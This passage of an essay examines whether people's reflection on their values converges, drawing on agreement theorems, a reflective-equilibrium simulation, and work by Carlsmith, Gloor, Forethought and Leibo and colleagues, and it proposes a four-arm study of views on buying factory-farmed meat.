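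More sessions make it easier to tell the two curves apart. At *t* = 30 the curves differ by 5 points, and researchers would have a good chance of detecting that difference with about 600 people if they had specified both curves beforehand. But researchers normally estimate the curves' parameters from the data, which lets them adjust either curve to fit a few more sessions.

The second curve can't hold indefinitely, because it passes 100% after about 940 sessions. It would have to flatten somewhere, but the first five sessions don't show where. Neither curve accounts for an argument that nobody thinks of until session 60. A level curve wouldn't prove that people had finished reflecting, since equal numbers could keep changing their minds in opposite directions. However long the study ran, researchers would still have to extrapolate to estimate the limit.

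### Settling on a view and agreeing with other people

Suppose further thought no longer changes Nadia's mind about taking in her father. She has reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles fit her judgements about particular cases. Her brother might settle on the opposite answer. An AI that serves many people's idealized values would need some agreement among them, so it matters whether reaching a settled view tends to bring people closer to agreement with each other.

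*Change My View?* (2026) summarises two theorems that make agreement look likely. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed that if two people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, start with open enough minds, and observe the same endless stream of evidence, their forecasts of future events will converge. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same starting beliefs can't disagree about the probability of an event if their estimates are common knowledge between them.

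Both theorems are about beliefs, so they give a reason to expect factual disputes to shrink, such as the French members' dispute about what better palliative care would achieve, but no reason to expect the same of disputes about what matters. Nadia and her brother could come to agree on how long their father will live, and how unhappy he would be in a care home, and still disagree about how far she should risk her marriage for him.

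Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that dialogues between two perfectly rational people eventually end in agreement. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they showed that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, could be the start of such a dialogue. Six months of stubborn disagreement therefore can't prove that two people would never agree, and a prediction that they will eventually agree can't be disproved unless it includes a date.

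A computer model suggests that agreement on principles may be hard to reach even under generous assumptions. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates communities of ten people who each reflect alone. A case is a list of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases may differ from the central one and still count.

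Suppose the cases are lies, and the features include whether the lie spares someone's feelings and whether anyone loses money. Nadia starts with a clearly acceptable lie and accepts any other that differs from it in at most one feature, six in total. She then considers a lie that differs in two features, and it seems fine to her. The method allows her to ignore the intuition, put the case aside for later, move to a new central case, or raise her tolerance. She still accepts six lies if she ignores the intuition, but she accepts 16 if she raises her tolerance to two features.

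Baumgaertner and Lassiter built the model so that each simulated person always reaches an equilibrium. When ten simulated people began with different rules, they usually finished with close to ten different ones. Starting from the same rule brought them closer to agreement, but they still drifted apart, and they drifted further when they had intuitions about more of the cases. They agreed well when they also shared a way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of the features, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases, a combination that real people rarely share.

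The model probably exaggerates the problem. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications favour success. That is true for each individual, but one simplification may work against agreement between people. Once a simulated person has accepted or rejected a case, she can never change her mind, so an early accident constrains everything after it. The simulated people also never talk to one another. Nadia, by contrast, can reconsider a lie she once excused, perhaps because her brother asks her about it. Still, the model shows that two people can follow the same method correctly, from the same starting point, and finish with different principles.

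Reflection might even drive people further apart. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so its present agreement is weak evidence of where reflection would lead.

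In the simplest version of such a walk, each person's view takes one step in a random direction at every session. After *n* sessions, the typical distance between two people is √(2*n*) steps, which is about 3 after five sessions and 14 after a hundred. If good reasons also pull both people a fifth of the way towards the same view at each session, the typical distance is about 2.2 steps after five sessions and only 2.4 after a hundred. As with the two curves, a short study would have trouble showing whether views will keep spreading apart. Researchers should at least record whether the spread between people is growing, as well as which way the average is moving.

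### Many idealizations and no privileged one

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why any one process of reflection should have the authority to determine what is valuable for a person, even if we could find out where it leads. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that the present Carlsmith can't understand, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no fact that settles whether the being has discovered his true values or has become an alien.

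One idealization process may be best regardless of what the person thinks of it. Carlsmith considers full information the most promising candidate, but someone who knew all the facts would still have to decide how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition. We could instead use the process the person now favours, but she may be torn between several or favour one she would regret. If we ask which process her idealized self would favour, we first have to decide how to idealize her.

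Reflection may be path dependent. If Nadia reads a Stoic philosopher before a socialist one, she may finish with different values than if she had read them in the other order, even if she reads both in full. Her reflection would then have several possible end points, and a researcher who reports one of them as her idealized values has chosen it over the others.

Approval after the event doesn't solve this problem. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would dread reading it but be glad afterwards that she had, and someone who has been brainwashed might be glad of it too. This is a problem for the studies discussed earlier, because their best available test was often whether participants endorsed their own change of view. Researchers could at least ask people beforehand which influences they would trust.

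In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor describes an almost ideal place to think, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and the ability to run experiments on copies of oneself. Even there, a person would have to make repeated judgement calls. If she reflects alone, loneliness may distort her thinking, and if she invites friends, she may drift towards their values. The adviser has to choose how to order and word its arguments. The outside world is also on pause, so she may never feel the urgency that makes some people devote their lives to a cause.

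People who run actual studies make the same choices less visibly. The organisers of the French convention decided who would speak first, and whoever wrote the instructions for Yun's chatbot decided that it should keep changing the subject. Gloor asks why someone who trusts her judgement enough to design her own reflection shouldn't trust it on some moral questions straight away. He calls her values under-defined if different runs of the reflection would give her different values and nothing about her makes one run the right one. He still thinks reflection is clearly worthwhile for people who don't yet know the options well, and that almost nobody should be completely open-minded or completely closed-minded.

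### Whether there is shared ground to find

Moorhouse and MacAskill add reasons to doubt that different people's reflections would converge. People with very different outlooks agree that health and wealth are good partly because these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once everyone has enough of them. The ethicists' agreement about executions could also end if new research showed that executions prevented many murders, because the consequentialists might then support them while the deontologists still opposed them.

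People can also change their views to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the leader of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A panel study would have recorded a lasting and eventually sincere change of view, but the pressure probably explains that change better than reflection does.

The Forethought essay also describes "free parameters", questions that a moral view must answer but that its main principles leave open. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are happiest. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason why different people would give the same answers if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. They consider agreement more likely if there are such facts, though people might still not care enough to act on them.

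In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the search for a shared goal and deny that society is held together by a hidden objective that everyone's idealized self would endorse. In their view, norms, courts and legislatures let people live together despite disagreeing about fundamental values. They add that communities differ in which kinds of argument they accept, so more argument may not bring them closer. They also criticise Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition for suggesting that moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people would disown.

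*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) calls the assumption that ideal reasoners end up agreeing the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compares it to the parallel axiom in geometry. Mathematicians can replace the parallel axiom and get a different but consistent geometry. The paper suggests that AI safety could likewise do without the assumption of convergence.

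This criticism is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who doesn't require people's extrapolated wishes to converge on everything. But if they overlap very little, his AI would have very little to act on. The French convention is consistent with both views, since its members largely agreed about care but had to settle assisted dying by voting. Leibo and colleagues may be right that the vote was more useful than another year of discussion, but that doesn't show which of the remaining disagreements another year would have resolved.

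### Looking for views that fail

Supporters of idealized values can reply that separate paths of reflection may have a lot in common. Carlsmith himself doubts that any plausible version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. If a person would reject something she now does no matter how she reflected, she has a good reason to stop, even if different paths would lead her to different conclusions about everything else.

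This suggests that researchers could aim more modestly to find present views that fail under reflection. A view fails if people who hold it tend to give it up along every route of reflection they would have trusted beforehand, and don't return to it later. Researchers don't need to know what replaces it. Nadia might never work out what she owes her father, but her sessions could show that she can't go on believing she owes him nothing.

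The modest aim also avoids much of the worry about free parameters. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly perfect future, and they think small moral differences could ruin it by someone's standards. Researchers who ask whether one practice survives reflection need far less agreement.

It still requires extrapolation, since a view that fails by session 10 might recover by session 50. Someone also still has to choose the process by deciding which routes count. But Yudkowsky's distinction between steering people and warning them helps here, because a warning that a view often fails leaves the person free to look at the reasons and keep the view.

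### One study built from the designs

A study with this aim could test the view that buying meat from factory farms is morally acceptable. Many people hold this view, there are arguments for and against it, and researchers can observe what people choose to eat. The hypothesis would be that a substantial share of those who hold the view would give it up after hearing both sides at length, in either order, and would still reject it a year later.

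The researchers would first question volunteers twice in one week, using different wordings. They would admit people who gave the same answer both times, twice as many supporters of the view as opponents, and assign them at random to four arms:

| Arm | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence first | Studies the case that buying the meat is acceptable | Studies the case against |
| Criticism first | Studies the case against | Studies the case that it is acceptable |
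| Undirected | Discusses the question without supplied arguments | Continues in the same way |
| Questions only | Answers the surveys | Answers the surveys |

People in the first three arms would attend an hour-long session every two weeks, 12 in all. They would talk with a new partner each time, so that no one partner could steer them. They would start each session from a page of their earlier conclusions and end by revising it, which would give the researchers a record of their reasons. Advocates on each side would write the arguments, and their opponents would check them for factual errors. Before the first session, participants would list what would make them distrust a change in their view, such as disgust at a photograph or the wish to please a partner.

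The waves would take place at the start and after 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. In each wave, participants would answer the question twice within a week, to lower the noise floor. If the two answers were independent, someone who gives her favoured answer 86% of the time would give the other answer both times in only 2% of waves (0.14²). People who waver more would give it both times more often, and the questions-only arm would provide an estimate of how often. At months 6 and 18, participants would also order meals for a month later.

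Suppose that by month 18, 10% of the original supporters in the questions-only arm have rejected the view both times, compared with 20% in each of the arms that heard both sides. Researchers would need about 200 supporters per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. To show that the order of the arguments hardly matters, they would need about 275 per arm at the end, which would give them an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point difference between the two orders.

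They should expect to lose many people before then. Lyu's study lost about a fifth in three weeks, and Colby's more than half in under three years. Allowing for 40% gives:

275 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 460 supporters per arm

With 230 opponents in each arm as well, the study would start with 2,760 people. The sessions would take up to 25,000 hours in total. That is a lot, but it is less than the French members gave, which was about 40,000 hours if each of their 27 days lasted eight hours.

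Dropout could still bias the result. The questions-only arm takes much less effort, so fewer people would probably leave it, while people who dislike having their view challenged might leave the other arms. The researchers should pay separately for the final survey, so that someone can quit the sessions without quitting the study. They should also report a cautious estimate that counts everyone missing from the final survey as unchanged. If 40% were missing from each arm, the 20% and 10% in the example would become 12% and 6%, and the difference would shrink to 6 points.

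Several results would count against the hypothesis, and the researchers should commit to them in advance:

- At month 18, the arms that heard both sides have given up the view hardly more often than the questions-only arm. Either the arguments had little effect or it wore off, as the policy changes did after America in One Room.
- The defence-first and criticism-first arms differ by 10 points or more. The outcome would then depend heavily on the order of the arguments.
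- Opponents abandon their view as often as supporters abandon theirs. The sessions would then seem to unsettle whatever people believe, without exposing a weakness in one view.
- Most of those who changed their minds disown the change after reading their old pages and both sides' best arguments again, or changed for a reason that they had said they would distrust.

The meal orders would be a weaker test, because someone may still order the meat next month if her family expects it, even though she now thinks buying it is wrong. But if almost everyone who rejected their old view still ordered the meat, the researchers should doubt that they really held the new one.

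The undirected arm would help to explain a positive result. If people in it gave up the view as often as those who heard both sides, time and conversation were probably enough to change their minds. If they gave it up no more often than people in the questions-only arm, the supplied arguments caused the change, and another team should repeat the study with new arguments to see whether people still give up the view.
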